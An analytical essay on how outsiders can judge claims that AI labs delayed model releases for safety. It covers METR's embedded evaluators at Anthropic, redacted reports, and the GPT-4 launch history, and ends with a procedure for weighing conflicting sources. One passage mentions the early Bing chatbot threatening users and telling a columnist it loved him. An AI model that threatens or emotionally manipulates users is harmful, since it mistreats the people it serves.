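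Anthropic's own model, Claude, also criticized the August report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude considered one fully redacted incident among the most informative about the models' alignment. Claude also wrote that senior people had argued for and against raising the risk level. These are useful leads for a journalist, but they aren't independent evidence because Anthropic controls what Claude can read.

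### What embedded evaluators could confirm about a delay

In his September essay, Amodei promised to give "embedded evaluators" lasting access much like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced the terms of access for METR, a third-party evaluator. Six METR staff got office space, company computers and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic cannot veto their publication of a risk analysis.

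METR had been working inside Anthropic since 12 August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks there, held around fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

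With similar access, evaluators could check most of the facts that outsiders lack about a delay, including the planned start date and where the freed chips and staff went. They could also find out which test results or security findings the decision-makers had seen, and when. They couldn't observe anyone's motives directly, but they might be able to read what executives wrote to each other when they made the decision, which is the next best evidence.

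Publishing the answer is harder. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which could easily include a training schedule. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. So evaluators might be able to write that a run was ready in November but was delayed for security work, without giving the dates readers would need to check this.

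A company's public wording can hide how uncertain the company is. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the true figure might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public statement may have been Anthropic's honest best guess, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

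Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't do this job. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks many of METR's staff would fail the independence rules for accountants, and adds that METR is too small and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

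The last point seems the strongest, because Anthropic could end METR's access just when a delay looked suspicious, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Social ties might make an evaluator too generous about whether a risk is "low", which is a matter of judgment. Misreporting whether a training run was ready on a certain day would be much riskier, because dozens of employees would know. METR has also published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, though it agreed with the company's overall conclusion in all three of the risk-report reviews described here.

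Companies also rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could verify or falsify, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. For example, Amodei promised to extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory. An evaluator with full access could report that Anthropic said it was satisfied, but not whether it should have been. A company would have to write down its planned date and its conditions for going ahead before asking evaluators to vouch for a delay.

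METR's eleven-week assessment ended on 29 October, and Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November. The assessment covered the speed of research, so it does not confirm the delay.

### How the story of GPT-4 changed

Nobody had this kind of access when OpenAI was preparing GPT-4, but so many other sources have since become available that the case is a good one to practice on.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. A few weeks later, in *Our approach to AI safety*, it wrote that it had spent more than six months after training making the model safer and better aligned. This is consistent with the system card, which says training ended in August 2022. More than 50 outside experts had tried to find dangerous behaviour. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than the previous model to answer forbidden requests and 40% more likely to give factual answers. The first improvement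 is mostly about safety, but any company selling a chatbot would want the second, so the months after training served both safety and commercial purposes.

The planned schedule makes the six months look less like a delay. In February 2023, the New York Times reported, citing people familiar with OpenAI, that the company had planned to release GPT-4 early that year. If the plan already included all the safety work, March was roughly on time. The safety work might still have lengthened the plan, but we'd need to see an earlier plan to know.

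On the day OpenAI launched GPT-4, Microsoft revealed that its new Bing chatbot had been running on the model since 7 February. People from a waiting list had therefore been using an early version for 35 days. During that time, Bing threatened some users and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft evidently had enough chips to serve many people and thought the product was good enough to release to them. This makes a lack of chips or quality a less likely reason for the last five weeks of the delay, although OpenAI may have needed more chips and a better product for its own launch. Holding back GPT-4 also protected the public less than OpenAI's account implied.

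In June 2024 Kokotajlo, by then a former OpenAI employee, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tried a version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without approval from the Deployment Safety Board. The board, a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI, was supposed to review such releases. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. It later admitted that small trials had included results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand. Kokotajlo's account was more accurate than Microsoft's first statement, even though he had less access to the records.

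Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. In 2025, the journalist Keach Hagey reported that Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Hagey wrote that Toner asked for the documents and found approval for only one. OpenAI's directors learned about the India test from an employee after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it.

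Toner was in a position to know what the board was told, and she checked a claim against documents. But she had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and lost her seat when he returned, so she had an interest in showing that she'd been right. OpenAI, for its part, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI's summary attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety. OpenAI paid for that investigation and never published the full report.

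### What the trial added

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in April 2026, which put several of these people under oath. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner, Mira Murati (the former technology chief) and Ilya Sutskever (the former chief scientist) to attack Altman's credibility. OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to damage a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati testified that Altman hadn't always told her the truth, but also that Musk had created chaos, so she doesn't seem to have tailored her evidence to suit either man.

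Tasha McCauley, another former director, gave the most specific evidence on releases. She testified that Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo, a later model from November 2023, from safety review. Hagey had reported that Murati checked this claim with the company's top lawyer at the time, who didn't support it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* adds that the India test was one of the warning signs that led the board to fire Altman.

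Some coverage seems to have merged these two events and placed the GPT-4 Turbo dispute in India. That can't be right if the India test took place in 2022, a year before GPT-4 Turbo came out. A reader who missed this might think two sources contradicted each other about one release when they were describing different releases.

Expert testimony can also rest on facts that a lawyer asked the witness to assume. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer asked an expert on non-profits to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. The expert testified that no board could accept such conduct. His answer was an opinion about how boards should behave, and it doesn't show that the assumption was true.

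In recorded testimony, Toner said that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Lopatto, 2026). If the methods were still slapdash in 2022, even a completed review might have given OpenAI little evidence about whether GPT-4 was safe.

The reported testimony therefore reveals a good deal about how OpenAI handled safety reviews and how reliably Altman described them. But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, so the testimony adds almost no evidence about why GPT-4 came out in March 2023 rather than a few months earlier.

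### A verdict on GPT-4

When sources conflict, this procedure helps:

1. Write down the claim precisely enough that it could be false. "OpenAI cared about safety" won't do. "Safety work made the public wait at least a month longer for GPT-4" will.
2. Check that the sources are describing the same event.
3. Separate what each source saw from what it heard, guessed or assumed.
4. Look for facts that opponents agree on, and for admissions that hurt the person making them. Kokotajlo and Microsoft had opposite interests, so their eventual agreement about India nearly settles that question.
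5. Discount a source only for the kind of claim on which it has been unreliable. Altman's reported misstatements were about approvals, so they count most against OpenAI's claims about approvals.
6. Ask which document would settle the matter, and who has it.
7. State the verdict as a probability, and say what would change it.

Here is how the probability might move for the claim in step 1. The percentages are rough judgments, and someone else might reasonably choose different ones:

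| Evidence | What it added | Chance that safety work added at least a month |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's account, 2023 | More than six months of safety work after training | 75% |
| New York Times, February 2023 | OpenAI had planned an early-2023 release | 60% |
| Microsoft, March 2023 | An early version was already good enough for Bing | 65% |
| Kokotajlo and Microsoft, 2024 | Users in India had tried it without a safety review | 60% |
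| Toner and Hagey, 2024–2025 | Altman misreported safety approvals | 55% |
| Trial testimony, 2026 | More about safety reviews, little about GPT-4's release date | 55% |

It is slightly more likely than not that safety work delayed GPT-4's public release by at least a month. The chance that it accounts for the full six months is perhaps 10%, since OpenAI also had to turn the model into a product during that time. It is about 95% likely that OpenAI did substantial safety work before the launch. The system card describes that work in detail, many outside experts took part in it, and no later account contradicts this.

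An internal launch plan from autumn 2022 would change these estimates more than any further testimony about Altman's character. If the plan showed that the product was ready by December and the launch was waiting for fixes to problems the testers had found, the 55% should rise to about 90%. If it showed that OpenAI had chosen March for commercial reasons and fitted the safety work into the time available, the 55% should fall below 20%.
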